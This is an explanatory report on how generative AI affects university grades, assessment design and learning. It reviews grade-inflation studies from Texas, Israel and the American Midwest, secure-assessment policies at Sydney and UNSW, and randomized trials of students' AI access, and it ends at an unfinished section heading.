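David Grundy, who directs digital education at Newcastle University Business School, objects to opening a misconduct case because a detector flagged a student's work. In *The Unfairness of AI-Flagged Academic Misconduct Investigations in UK Universities*, he argues that the initial suspicion biases everything that follows. An examiner who has seen a score of 100% may well take a nervous answer as a sign of guilt. A university could reduce this bias by having someone who hasn't seen the score conduct the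 viva, and by holding short vivas with a random sample of other students, so that being invited doesn't imply an accusation.

A university could also measure its detector's false positive rate before using it on anyone. Most universities hold essays from before ChatGPT, often with records of each student's course and first language. A university could remove the names and, following data-protection rules, run a few thousand of these essays through the detector to see how often it wrongly flags its own students, and which groups of students it wrongly flags most often.

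## Have grades risen because of AI?

If AI does part of students' coursework, grades should have risen most in the courses where it is most useful. Universities record every grade, so researchers can look for this rise without working out who wrote any particular essay. Studies at large universities in Texas, Israel and the American Midwest have produced conflicting results.

### Comparing changes, not levels

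Grades were rising long before ChatGPT. At Harvard, the share of A grades grew from 24% in 2005 to 60.2% in 2025, according to figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026). A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to AI the effects of everything else that raised grades, including any leniency left over from the pandemic.

Difference-in-differences is a method that removes the grade changes all courses share. Researchers measure how much grades changed in courses whose tasks AI can do, then subtract the change in courses whose tasks it can't. For example, they could subtract the change in a laboratory course from the change in an essay course.

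| Share of A grades | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay course | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Laboratory course | 35% | 40% | +5 points |

The estimated effect of AI is 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points. This estimate assumes that without AI, the share of A's would have changed by the same amount in both courses, which economists call parallel trends. It doesn't matter that the essay course started with more A's. But if its share of A's had already been growing by two points a year more than the laboratory course's, the old trend would account for six of the seven points. Researchers can check whether the shares moved together before ChatGPT, but nobody can observe how they would have moved afterwards without it. The method also misses any effect that AI has on both courses equally.

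### The Texas study

Chirikov applied this method to the Texas university whose syllabi he had already analysed for AI rules. He used 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses from the autumn terms of 2018 to 2025. The university publishes how many students in each class received each grade, but nothing about individual students.

Chirikov scored each course's exposure to AI from its autumn 2022 syllabus, which came out about three months before ChatGPT. A language model listed everything students had to do as a verb and an object, such as "write essay" or "read paper", and he counted repeated tasks once. The exposure score is the share of tasks that involve writing or coding. A course in which students write an essay, read papers, solve problems and give a talk would score 0.25, close to the average of 0.24. Because the score is based on the 2022 syllabus, it isn't affected by later changes to the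 course, such as replacing essays with exams.

Chirikov then estimated β in this equation:

share of A grades = the course's usual level + the general level that year + β × exposure (from 2023 on) + chance variation.

He estimated β at 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six. This is the effect of moving from an exposure of zero (a course with no writing or coding tasks) to an exposure of one (a course with only those tasks). Few courses have an exposure near one, and three-quarters are below 0.37. The average exposure is 0.24, so the estimated effect for an average course is 13 × 0.24, or about three percentage points.

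The average share of A's across all the courses rose from 44.0% in 2022 to 47.8% in 2025, which includes any change unrelated to AI. The "30%" figure is the 13-percentage-point rise divided by the 2022 share of 44%, so it also describes the move from no AI exposure to full exposure. Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026) instead reported that excellent grades had risen by 30% in classes where AI is useful. Chirikov's abstract can be read the same way, because it gives the 13 points as the rise in courses with "more AI-exposed tasks" and doesn't mention the exposure scale.

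Most of the extra A's probably went to students who would otherwise have narrowly missed one. In Chirikov's tables, on the same zero-to-one scale, the share of A-minus grades fell by four points and B-plus by three, while the share of C's fell by only one, which could be chance. That suggests much smaller jumps than the one he described to Axios when he said "we have a C student who is now an A student".

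The result is also almost entirely about writing. Only 7% of the courses had any coding task, and the estimate for coding alone was three points with a margin of error of about 25. The sample has too few such courses to show how much AI affects programming grades.

### Homework and oral presentations

To find out why grades rose, Chirikov split the courses by how much of the final grade came from take-home work. Full exposure raised the share of A's by about two percentage points in courses where take-home work counted for 30% or less of the grade, and by about 18 points in the others. He argues that if AI had made students more skilled, their exam grades would have risen too, so students were probably using AI to do some of their homework.

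The difference between the two kinds of course is large but imprecise, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The estimate for the exam-heavy courses could be off by nine points either way, so a moderate rise there is possible.

Chirikov ran another check with oral presentations, which he expected AI to help with much less. If courses with many presentations had seen the same rise, something other than AI would probably have caused it. He found an effect of six points, which was not statistically significant, but the margin of error was about 18 points, so the check can't rule out an effect as large as the one for writing. Students can also have a chatbot write their slides and script, and the study of the Israeli university classed presentations as work that AI can help with.

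### The Israeli study

Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, followed about 37,000 students in some 5,700 courses at a leading Israeli university. They compared two kinds of course: those in which home assignments, home exams and presentations made up at least 40% of the grade, and those in which they made up at most 10%. Because they had individual students' grades, they could compare the same student's results in both kinds.

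In Hausman and colleagues' main analysis, grades in the mostly take-home courses rose by 0.97 points out of 100 in 2022–23 and by 1.48 in 2023–24, relative to the exam and laboratory courses. Take-home courses tend to be smaller and are more often in the humanities, so they also matched each one with a similar course assessed under supervision. Matching lowered the estimates to 0.6 to 0.8 points in the first year and 0.5 to 0.7 in the second, and the second-year estimates were no longer statistically significant. Their summary gives a range of 0.6 to 1.3 points.

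These figures average over everyone in the course, including students who didn't use AI. Hausman and colleagues estimate that using AI raised grades by 3.5 points in the first year, which they get by dividing 0.97 points by the share of students who had adopted it, 27.7%. That share comes from a survey question that 90 students answered, so it represents about 25 people. They were recalling in 2025 when they had started using AI.

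A bigger weakness is that Hausman and colleagues classified courses in a way that let them change groups from year to year. If a strict lecturer responded to ChatGPT by replacing her take-home essay with an exam, her course would leave the take-home group, and that group's average would rise without any student getting a better mark. When the researchers measured take-home work on a continuous scale and held each course's level fixed, the first-year effect of moving from none to all take-home work barely changed, at 0.6 points instead of 0.7, but the second-year effect fell from 1.1 points to 0.3. By then, 79% of the surveyed students were using AI, so a real effect should have grown. Some of the drop may have occurred because old classifications become less accurate as courses change, but the first-year rise is the more trustworthy result.

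### The Midwestern study

In July 2026, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues published *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, which questions whether AI has generally raised grades in this way. They used records of 138,386 students at a large public university in the Midwest from 2016 to 2025. For each course, they used 2019 syllabi to measure the share of the final grade that came from unsupervised work, such as homework, papers and open-book exams. Because the syllabi predate the pandemic and ChatGPT, neither could have affected this share. Their main analysis covered the 1,391 courses where they could measure it.

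The estimated effect of AI on grades depends heavily on whether the pandemic's effect lasted beyond 2022. The team compared courses graded entirely on unsupervised work with courses that had none, using a scale on which an A is worth 4.0 points. Relative to 2016–2019, grades in the unsupervised courses were 0.060 points lower during 2020–2022 and 0.010 points higher from 2023 on. If the pandemic's effect ended in 2022, the AI effect is 0.010 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the pandemic's effect persisted, AI must also have offset the 0.060-point drop, so the AI effect is about 0.07 points, which is statistically significant. The team sees no way to tell from the data which assumption is right, and draws firm conclusions only where both agree.

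The share of students with at least an A rose by an estimated 10.7 percentage points if the pandemic's effect on grades had ended, and by 3.0 if it persisted. Only the larger estimate is statistically significant. The parallel-trends assumption also looks doubtful here, because A's had been increasing faster in the unsupervised courses since 2016. Failure rates didn't change detectably, whereas Hausman and colleagues found a 30% drop in the chance of failing.

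In course evaluations, students' reported interest in the subject rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and perceived workload fell by 0.27, assuming that the pandemic's effect had ended. Neither changed significantly if the effect was assumed to persist. Students' ratings of how much a course had advanced their understanding did not change significantly under either assumption, though students who relied on a chatbot might well believe they had understood the material even if they had not.

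### Why the studies disagree

The three studies disagree less than they first appear to. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues converted all their results to the four-point scale, on which a B-plus is 0.3 points higher than a B.

| Study | Courses compared | Effect on the average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hausman and colleagues, first year | Mostly take-home against mostly supervised | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Chirikov | Some writing or coding tasks against none | 0.03 |
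| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, if the pandemic's effect ended | Over two-thirds unsupervised against under one-third | −0.02 |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, if it persisted | Same | 0.05 |

The Israeli result is a range because marks out of 100 do not convert exactly to grade points. Every estimate is at most about a third of the step from a B to a B-plus, and most of the differences between the estimates could be due to chance. For comparison, average grades at the Midwestern university rose by 0.14 points between the years before the pandemic and the years after ChatGPT's release, a figure that combines all the causes its courses had in common.

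Some of the remaining gap probably arises because the researchers measured exposure differently. A mathematics course graded on problem sets has low exposure on Chirikov's scale and high exposure in the Midwestern study. The Midwestern syllabi also came from an archive to which lecturers mostly contributed voluntarily. The archive lacked some of the largest programmes, including business and computer science, and lecturers who upload a syllabus may be more likely to adapt their assignments to AI. Either could hide a rise in grades elsewhere in the university.

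The pandemic matters less to the Texas result. Chirikov's estimate for A's stayed at 13 points when he left out 2020 and was 11 when he started the comparison in 2021. He also found no sign that grades in exposed courses were already trending differently before ChatGPT, but such tests can easily miss a slow drift. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues calculated that tests on their data would miss a drift large enough to create a false effect of 0.12 grade points half the time, and Chirikov's estimated effect on the average grade at full exposure is the same size. A modest rise in A's in writing courses at the Texas university is still the most likely explanation, but other universities may not have had the same rise.

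### Do higher grades mean less learning?

Even if AI caused the rise, grades alone can't show that students learned less. A chatbot that comments on drafts could make some students better writers. Chirikov expects such an improvement to raise exam grades too, but better writing would affect grades in an essay course and not in one that relies on multiple-choice exams. His comparison of homework-heavy and exam-heavy courses is therefore stronger evidence against a broad gain in knowledge than against a gain in writing skill. Supervised writing tasks, set at the same standard before and after ChatGPT, would show whether students' own writing had improved.

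Grades may also have risen because marking became more lenient. Axios quotes Chirikov as saying that lecturers sometimes have an incentive to mark generously, because student evaluations can affect their promotion. Leniency would explain the Texas results only if it grew faster in writing courses after 2022, mainly in those with a lot of homework. That could have happened, since a lecturer who suspects AI use but can't prove it may find it easier to give an A than to argue. A university could test this by mixing essays from 2019 and 2025, removing the dates and having the same people mark them all. If the newer essays did no better, marking had probably become more lenient.

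Students may also have changed which courses they take. Total enrolment in exposed courses in Texas didn't change detectably, but stronger students could have replaced weaker ones without affecting the total. Comparing the same student across courses, as the Israeli and Midwestern teams did, largely accounts for this, but not for students who choose take-home courses because AI will help them there. To check for that, researchers would need records of which courses students chose and how they had done before, ideally combined with data on their AI use.

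Lecturers can also change the work they assign, for example by replacing a difficult essay with short exercises that almost everyone passes. Chirikov's exposure score wouldn't reflect such changes because it dates from 2022, but later syllabi might show them. At the Midwestern university, unsupervised work made up between 50% and 63% of the grade in the typical student's courses after ChatGPT's release, with no visible break when it came out. Of 81 lecturers surveyed by Hausman and colleagues, 30% said they had added in-class work, but the researchers couldn't find this change in the university's records.

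Assessment may now be changing faster. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) reports that Princeton's scheduled take-home final exams fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later. Changes this large could bring grades back down in courses where students use AI as much as before.

The most direct check is to compare each student's homework with their supervised exams. *Argus* (2026) describes a system that scores homework for signs of AI use. In spring 2020, students whose homework showed more of these signs did slightly better in exams, with a correlation of 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was near zero in 2022 and 2023, and about −0.52 for both midterm exams in spring 2026. This could be because some students had AI do their homework and got less practice, or because weaker students use AI more often.

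Wang, Xia and Ye (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, compared homework with supervised exams in three university mathematics courses taught by the same instructor. They found that homework scores predicted exam results poorly in the more advanced courses, which they attribute to AI. But they had no data from before ChatGPT, and harder exams could produce the same pattern. Exam nerves also lower some students' marks, whether or not they used AI at home.

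Records that follow the same people over time are better evidence. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. After pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, while their monthly closed-book exam scores fell by 20% within six months. This is the pattern to look for in universities, although adults who choose their own subjects may respond differently.

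Hausman and colleagues come closest to such a test at a university. Among second-year students who had taken a mostly take-home introductory course, they compared those who entered after ChatGPT's release with earlier entrants. The later group scored 0.9 points higher in second-year courses where AI could help and 0.5 points lower in those where it couldn't. The 0.5-point drop could easily be due to chance, so it is at most a hint that early use of AI leaves gaps in what students learn. Randomised trials such as *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* measure learning more directly.

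### What employers can infer from an A

Some employers are relying more on grades, which may be becoming less informative. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, 42% of American employers use grade averages in hiring, up from 37% in 2023. Few entry-level postings on the careers site Handshake ask for a grade average, but nearly a quarter of those that do require at least 3.5, compared with 9% in 2020.

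Chirikov's estimates suggest how much grades could mislead an employer. In a class of 100 where every task is writing, the number of A's would rise from 44 to 57. If the 13 extra students wrote no better than before, nearly a quarter of the A's would overstate ability. In a course of average exposure, about three of 47 A's would. A single transcript would therefore be only slightly less reliable on average, but comparisons between subjects would suffer more. A student who took only writing courses could gain up to 0.12 points over one who took none, enough to lift a 3.4 average past a 3.5 cut-off.

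Hausman and colleagues consider the narrowing gap between strong and weak students' marks the greater harm. In 2022–23, in mostly take-home courses, the mark separating the bottom quarter of a class from the rest rose by 3.0 points, while the mark separating the top quarter rose by 0.7. These two marks are normally about nine points apart, so the gap shrank by roughly a quarter.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no such loss of information when they tested how well American college admission tests predict grades. Before the pandemic, students who scored 100 points higher on the SAT earned, on average, 0.21 more grade points than others in the same course. The link has since weakened overall, but not detectably more in courses with a lot of unsupervised work. This is only partly reassuring, because if AI lifted everyone's essays equally, test scores would predict grades as well as before,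 but employers would still overestimate how well graduates write on their own.

The effect on a student who doesn't use AI depends largely on how the lecturer sets grades. If the lecturer marks to a fixed standard, her mark stays the same, though she looks weaker beside classmates whose marks went up. If only the top 20 students can get an A, each classmate whom AI lifts into the top 20 pushes someone else out, and she may drop to an A-minus. Hausman and colleagues found no significant rise in grades in courses that adjust marks to a standard distribution, as one would expect whether or not students used AI. Average grades in such a course can therefore stay flat even if students who did the work lose higher grades to students who didn't.

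Quotas meant to fight grade inflation would make A's rarer, but in courses graded on take-home essays they could put students who don't use AI at a greater disadvantage. In May 2026, Harvard's faculty was voting on a proposal to cap the number of A's. In *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Chirikov said he wouldn't make quotas the main solution and would rather have departments review what each assignment measures.

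## What happens when assessment is supervised?

In Texas, A grades rose most in writing courses that relied on unsupervised take-home work. A university that wants marks to reflect students' own ability can write clearer rules on AI, or it can change the assignment so that breaking the rules is impossible or pointless. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, call a change in the instructions "discursive" and a change in the task "structural". They argue that universities have relied mainly on discursive changes, which can't protect validity because students can ignore them.

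One of Corbin and colleagues' examples is the "traffic light" scheme, in which an instructor labels an assignment red, amber or green to show how much AI students may use. Police and cameras enforce real traffic lights, but an instructor has no comparable way to enforce a red label on a take-home essay. The label may still make staff feel that the essay is secure, which Corbin's team calls an "enforcement illusion".

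### The same essay, with and without enforcement

Suppose the economics lecturer wants to know whether students can build their own argument about the minimum wage. She could make a discursive change by labelling the essay "AI for planning only" and asking for a signed declaration. A student could still have a chatbot write the whole essay and sign the declaration.

The lecturer could change the structure of the assessment by having students write the essay in a supervised room, with the four assigned papers on the desk and a question they haven't seen before. Or she could let them write it at home with any help they like, then have a tutor question each of them for ten minutes and give most of the marks for the answers. Students could still submit an AI-generated essay, but they would get few marks unless they understood it.

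Some redesigns look structural but are closer to giving students another instruction. A teaching guide from Duke Kunshan University in China recommends assessing planning documents, annotated drafts and reflective commentaries as well as oral explanations. A chatbot can produce all of these except the oral explanation, so asking for drafts does not prevent students from using one unless someone watches them write.

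What Middlebury students said they would do under a ban suggests that instructions still influence many students. But someone marking 100 essays can't tell which students obeyed, so every mark is in doubt even if most students follow the rule.

### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney bases its assessment policy on this distinction. Liu, a co-author of *Talk is cheap*, had already proposed the policy's "two-lane approach" with a colleague in 2023, so the paper is not an independent endorsement of that approach.

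The University of Sydney's *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence* divides assessments into two lanes. In the "secure" lane, staff supervise students in person and normally prohibit AI, though an examiner may allow it. In the "open" lane, students work unsupervised, and instructors can't prohibit AI but can advise on which uses help students learn.

| Task | Lane | Can she ban AI? |
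|---|---|---|
| Take-home essay | Open | No |
| Dissertation | Open | No |
| Online quiz done at home | Open | No |
| Written exam worth 30–60% | Secure | Yes |
| Oral exam worth 10–60% | Secure | Yes |
| Live questions about a submitted essay | Secure | Yes |

The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* rejects traffic lights and graded scales for open tasks, on the grounds that any restriction staff can't enforce damages validity. However, students must still acknowledge their AI use in open tasks, and staff have little way of knowing whether they do. The reasons students give elsewhere for hiding permitted use probably apply at Sydney too.

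### Securing a degree instead of every course

The University of Sydney plans secure tasks across a degree rather than requiring one in every course, largely because supervision is expensive and intrusive. According to *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, the university ran about 6,700 course offerings in 2024, with an average of 4.4 assessments each. It held around 1,900 exams and 460 tests during term, which students sat about 287,000 times in total.

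Even if each of these exams and tests had been for a different course, they would have covered only 35% of the offerings. Some of the other 4,300 or so offerings will have had laboratory tests, orals or supervised placements, which these figures don't include. Still, securing every course would have taken much more supervision.

A degree's coordinator checks that it has enough secure assessments by filling in a grid, with learning outcomes along the top and secure assessments down the side. Each cell shows whether the assessment introduces an outcome (1), develops it (2) or confirms that the student has mastered it (3). The coordinator also notes whether failing the assessment stops a student from progressing, and then counts the 3s under each outcome.

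The University of Sydney's *Assessment plan template* (2025) includes an illustrative grid for a physics degree. It lists ten secure assessments in five core courses, but only four test anything at mastery level, and all four test the same two outcomes. One of the four is an oral exam that a student can fail and still progress. The grid shows which outcomes the coordinator still needs to secure, which a count of exams would not show. Majors need their own grids, because two students on the same degree may share few courses.

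The new categories took effect in the second semester of 2025, after staff had relabelled existing assessments. Sydney expected full alignment across its degrees to take two or three years, starting with final-year assessments. On that timetable, the redesign should still be under way in late 2026 and finish in 2027 or 2028.

A university can relabel an essay as "open" immediately, but may take years to introduce a secure task for the same learning outcome. Until then, students may use AI freely on the essay while no secure task assesses that outcome. Carrigan (2026) sympathises with structural redesign but worries that universities have so few resources that trust in degrees could collapse before they complete it.

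### What Australia's regulator wants

Australia's Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA) asked every provider for a plan on AI, then commissioned guidance from assessment experts, including Dawson and Liu. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) consider it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty and advise universities to prioritise redesigning assessment over detecting AI use. They add that allowing any AI use in a task usually means allowing AI to do all of it.

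They describe three ways to organise secure assessment, without requiring any of them:

| Where the secure tasks go | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| At key points across the whole degree | Fewer secure tasks | Heavy coordination, and less freedom for students to choose courses |
| In every course | Quick to introduce, and lecturers keep control | Dozens of tasks to secure, with more supervision and administration |
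| Across groups of courses in some parts of a degree, and in single courses elsewhere | Suits large degrees with many specialisms | Students may find the variation confusing |

Lodge and colleagues regard planning assessment across the whole degree as the most comprehensive response. It suits professional degrees such as medicine, where students take much the same courses, but they know of few successful examples in flexible degrees. A student who takes courses from several departments could miss the ones that contain the secure tasks.

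The guidance isn't binding, but universities have a growing reason to act on it. In its July 2025 slides, *TAFE Talks*, the regulator TEQSA said it planned to consider how providers manage AI risk when it renews their registration and accredits courses. Lead author Jason Lodge wrote that September that TEQSA would move to a regulatory approach in 2026 (*From Compass to Map*).

### UNSW makes exams a choice that needs a reason

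A UNSW policy that took effect on 1 June 2026 changed when staff may hold invigilated exams. They may do so only if an accrediting body requires it, or if the degree needs a secure check at that point and an exam is the best way to provide one. Most of the policy's assessment requirements apply from the third term.

From January 2027, every learning outcome of a degree must have at least one secure assessment. If a course contains the only secure assessment for an outcome, students who fail that assessment fail the course, regardless of their other marks. UNSW has given departments until January 2028 to redesign assessment across whole degrees.

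UNSW is tightening its checks while expanding ChatGPT Edu to 80,000 students, staff and researchers, according to iTnews' *UNSW reveals new measures to deal with AI cheating*.

Australian universities disagree about whether staff can supervise students remotely. Sydney requires supervision in person, whereas UNSW also accepts exams that staff invigilate online. The University of New England, which teaches many students at a distance, has separated secure "assurance tasks" from other work since early 2026 and counts online supervised exams as assurance tasks. Sydney's rule is safer, because a remote invigilator sees only what the camera shows. But it could require students who live hundreds of kilometres from campus to make a long journey for every secure task.

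### What supervision costs and what it can test

Supervised assessment takes more staff time in some formats than in others. The table below estimates staff time for an economics course with 300 students. It assumes that marking an essay or exam script takes 15 minutes, written exams last two hours, an exam hall needs one invigilator for every 50 students, and a computer lab seats 30 students with one supervisor. These assumptions are invented but plausible.

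| Format | Staff hours | What it tests well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home essay | 75 | What students can produce with any help available | What they can do alone |
| Handwritten exam | 87 | Recall, explanation, short arguments | Research, revision, work with data |
| Exam in a supervised computer lab | 95 | The same, plus coding, data analysis and some editing | Projects that take days |
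| 15-minute oral with one examiner | 75 | Understanding, response to objections | Written argument |
| Take-home essay and 10 minutes of questions | 125 | Whether students understand what they submitted | Whether they could have written it |

The oral takes no longer than marking essays because the examiner can decide the mark on the spot. But 75 hours is ten full working days for one person, and students who have finished can tell those still waiting what to expect. A second examiner would make the marks easier to defend on appeal but would double the staff time to 150 hours. A second oral in the same course would also double it. Kästner relies on teaching assistants for the conversations he requires after every assignment.

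A handwritten exam requires only 12 more hours of work than the essay, which helps explain its appeal. The computer lab is a better choice if students need to analyse data, but the ten groups would have to sit the exam at different times, so the lecturer would need several versions of the questions.

Supervision also has drawbacks beyond the staff hours it requires. The computing instructors interviewed by Gu and colleagues found that measures such as paper exams protected integrity in the short term, but they also reported more policing and worse relationships with students. The same interviews also support checking students' skills along the way. One instructor described students in a later programming course who struggled to assign a value to a variable, one of the first things a beginner learns, and suspected that they had cheated their way through earlier courses. A secure test at the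 end of the first course would have caught the problem sooner, whatever its cause.

Invigilators also cannot assume that a student without a laptop or phone is working unaided. An assessment expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) believes that wearable AI has doomed exams in their current form. That seems premature while staff can still ask students to take their glasses off, but keeping AI out of exams will get harder as it spreads to more devices.

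### Who does worse under supervision?

Some students need their glasses to read the exam paper. Sydney expects AI in hearing aids too, and an invigilator can't reasonably take one from a student who needs it to follow an oral exam. The university would have to check the device beforehand or lend the student another.

Timing is a more common problem. A student whose illness flares up can often finish an essay a few days late, and Sydney automatically grants short extensions for several kinds of open task, including written work. It doesn't grant them for exams, so the student has to apply for special consideration and may need to sit a different paper later. Disabled students can also get adjustments, such as extra time. These help, but students have to apply for them, including some who would have needed no adjustment to write an essay at home.

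Each format disadvantages different students. Handwriting is hard for students with some physical disabilities and for many others who now type almost everything. An oral exam avoids handwriting but may be worse for students who stammer, are very anxious or are working in a second language. It also can't be marked anonymously. Practice sessions and a second attempt would reduce the anxiety, though offering everyone a second attempt would double the 75 hours.

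Lodge and colleagues warn that a return to timed exams could worsen existing inequities. Unsupervised work is also inequitable, because some students can afford better AI than others, and students who obey a ban on AI compete with students who break it. A fair comparison would need the same students' marks in both kinds of assessment, broken down by disability and first language.

### The skills a two-hour test leaves out

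Chirikov, whose results suggest that homework marks have become less reliable, opposes moving all assessment into controlled settings. He told Kapoor that oral and handwritten exams cover only a narrow set of skills. Universities also teach skills that take prolonged work, which students learn partly by repeatedly revising a piece of writing or code. He fears that universities may lose what they were trying to teach if they assess only what fits in a short, supervised slot.

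This argument became more urgent in England in November 2026, when the Office for Students, the national regulator, called for reliable assessment, with sanctions possible (EconoTimes, *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable*, 2026). Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, called returning to in-person exams "the worst thing we could do" (Times Higher Education, *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*, 2026). Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues more mildly that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework.

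Sydney replies that secure tasks need to cover only a sample of a degree's content. Most assessment can stay open, because students who let AI do their learning will fail the secure tasks later. Exams have always relied on sampling, and it works well for knowledge. Suppose a degree covers 20 topics and a student has learned 14 of them, leaving the other six to a chatbot. If an exam draws five topics at random, the chance that it includes none of the six unlearned topics is only 13%. On average, the student will know 3.5 of the five topics, or 70%, which is also the share of the degree's topics she has learned.

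Sampling works less well for Chirikov's concern, because two-hour exams can't show whether a student can spend ten weeks researching a question, however many she sits. For a humanities degree, Sydney suggests securing a final-year writing project with several short supervised tasks and an oral. A student who writes two pages of her analysis under supervision and then defends her choice of sources has given good evidence that she can do the separate parts of the project. It remains uncertain whether she could have put them together without AI, but a supervisor who has met her every fortnight would have a fair idea.

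Dividing the marks is harder. Sydney acknowledges that marks motivate students, and suggests giving open tasks more weight because they take more effort. Suppose an open essay counts for 60% and an exam for 40%. A student who gets 80 for an AI-written essay and 30 in the exam finishes with 60 and passes. If she also has to pass the exam, and gets 50, her final mark is 68. Making the exam compulsory to pass therefore stops a student from passing the course without passing the exam, but an AI-written essay can still raise her final mark.

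Some Sydney departments have considered grading only the secure tasks and making open work pass or fail. The grades would then be reliable, but students would have good reason to do the minimum on essays and save their effort for exams, which is the crowding-out Chirikov fears. A compromise is to grade the essay through live questions about it, so that work on the essay still earns marks. On the assumptions above, this would take an extra 50 hours for 300 students.

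### Does redesign work?

None of the work described here shows that redesign has reduced misconduct. Corbin and colleagues based their case on an analysis of existing frameworks, and Lodge and colleagues drew on expert discussion. Sydney and UNSW are still introducing their reforms.

Individual courses provide only tentative evidence about the effects of supervision. Fowles and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of weekly code interviews from that of lifting the ban on AI. Kästner's conversations come closer to showing that supervision improves validity, because they identified students who couldn't explain their submitted work. Grades rose less in exam-heavy Texas courses, which suggests that supervision limits AI's effect on marks, but this doesn't show that those marks measure everything the courses were meant to teach.

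By contrast, Pisan removed exams from his AI course, where the midterm and final had made up 40% of the grade. In spring 2026, 46 students were graded on in-class exercises, weekly projects and a team project that they had to defend. He makes no claim about what they learned. When he asked groups of students to design a fair grading policy for a course like his, most groups included exams. An AI-written worksheet had listed supervised exams as one of four models to consider, so the idea wasn't entirely theirs, but they could have chosen an oral defence instead.

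Misconduct figures will be a poor guide to whether these reforms succeed. Once Sydney allows AI in every open task, a student who has a chatbot write her essay breaks no rule if she acknowledges it. Recorded cases could fall sharply even if students used AI as much as before.

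## Does AI access help or harm learning?

The University of Sydney expects students who let AI do their learning to fail its secure tasks later. Some probably will, but others may learn more with a chatbot than without one. Researchers study which effect is larger by giving some students access to AI and later testing everyone without it.

### Testing students after the AI is gone

A mark for work done with AI measures what a student and a chatbot can produce together, so it can overstate what the student has learned. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 students in a Carnegie Mellon course on mathematical proofs. About half got access to a chatbot and a tool that comments on draft proofs, while the rest got access only after the next exam. The students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but the two groups' scores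 did not differ significantly on the exam, which everyone took without AI.

Chen and colleagues decided at random which students got early access to AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in ability, motivation and everything else, so a later difference between them is due to either early access or chance. If the study had instead compared students who chose to use AI with those who didn't, AI might have looked harmful only because weaker students used it more. A 95% confidence interval gives roughly the range of true effects that would fit the result.

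Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are, so they can compare results from different tests. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 62% of her classmates.

### Learning about gene editing in 35 minutes

Contractor and Reyes published *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* in July 2026 and revised it in October. They gave 211 Middlebury undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and to write an essay of about 500 words. Students in some computer labs could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open, while students in the other labs could not use AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later they took a ten-question test and wrote a second essay, again without AI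 or notes. Nobody had told them to expect more tests.

The researchers checked who used AI with proctors in each lab, ChatGPT logs, a survey, and software that periodically captured the essays to detect large pasted blocks. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so, while about 1% of the others reported using it. The others had Google open, so some may have read its AI summaries, which would make the measured effect too small.

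The intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Average without AI access | Effect of AI access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test immediately afterwards | 56.3% correct | +7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) | 1.1 to 13.3 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | +3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) | −0.2 to 8.0 |
| First essay, AI available to one group | 5.50 out of 10 | +0.45 (0.34 standard deviations) | 0.06 to 0.85 |
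| Second essay, no AI | 4.47 out of 10 | +0.33 (0.24 standard deviations) | −0.04 to 0.70 |
| Share of time spent reading and searching | 44.5% | +4.4 points | 0.0 to 8.8 |
| Share of time spent writing | 53.4% | −5.3 points | −10.1 to −0.6 |
| Enjoyment | 5.22 out of 10 | +0.58 | −0.03 to 1.19 |

Both groups studied for about 33 minutes. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading, and they seem to have enjoyed the task slightly more.

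The immediate test probably exaggerates the gain. Students who had been allowed AI broke the rules of that test more often, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. The test a week later is more trustworthy because nobody was caught breaking the rules or admitted to it. The interval for its estimated effect just includes zero, but the second essay results also suggest a gain. AI access most likely produced a small lasting gain, far below the 25.5 points that students without access guessed they would have gained with it.

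Contractor and Reyes explain the result with an economic model. In it, a student divides her effort between reading and writing and learns from both. Using a chatbot as a tutor makes her reading more productive, but having it write the essay gives her less reason to read or write, because she can hand in a good essay without knowing much. In this experiment, the gain from tutoring was larger on average than the loss from having the chatbot write.

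The ChatGPT logs fit the model. Of the AI users, 61% used it only to support their own work, 9% only to do the work for them, and 27% did both. The students who only delegated submitted first essays rated 1.50 standard deviations above those of the group without AI, but their second essays were rated 0.14 below. This reversal comes from about six students, who chose to use AI in this way.

### A course chatbot that few students opened

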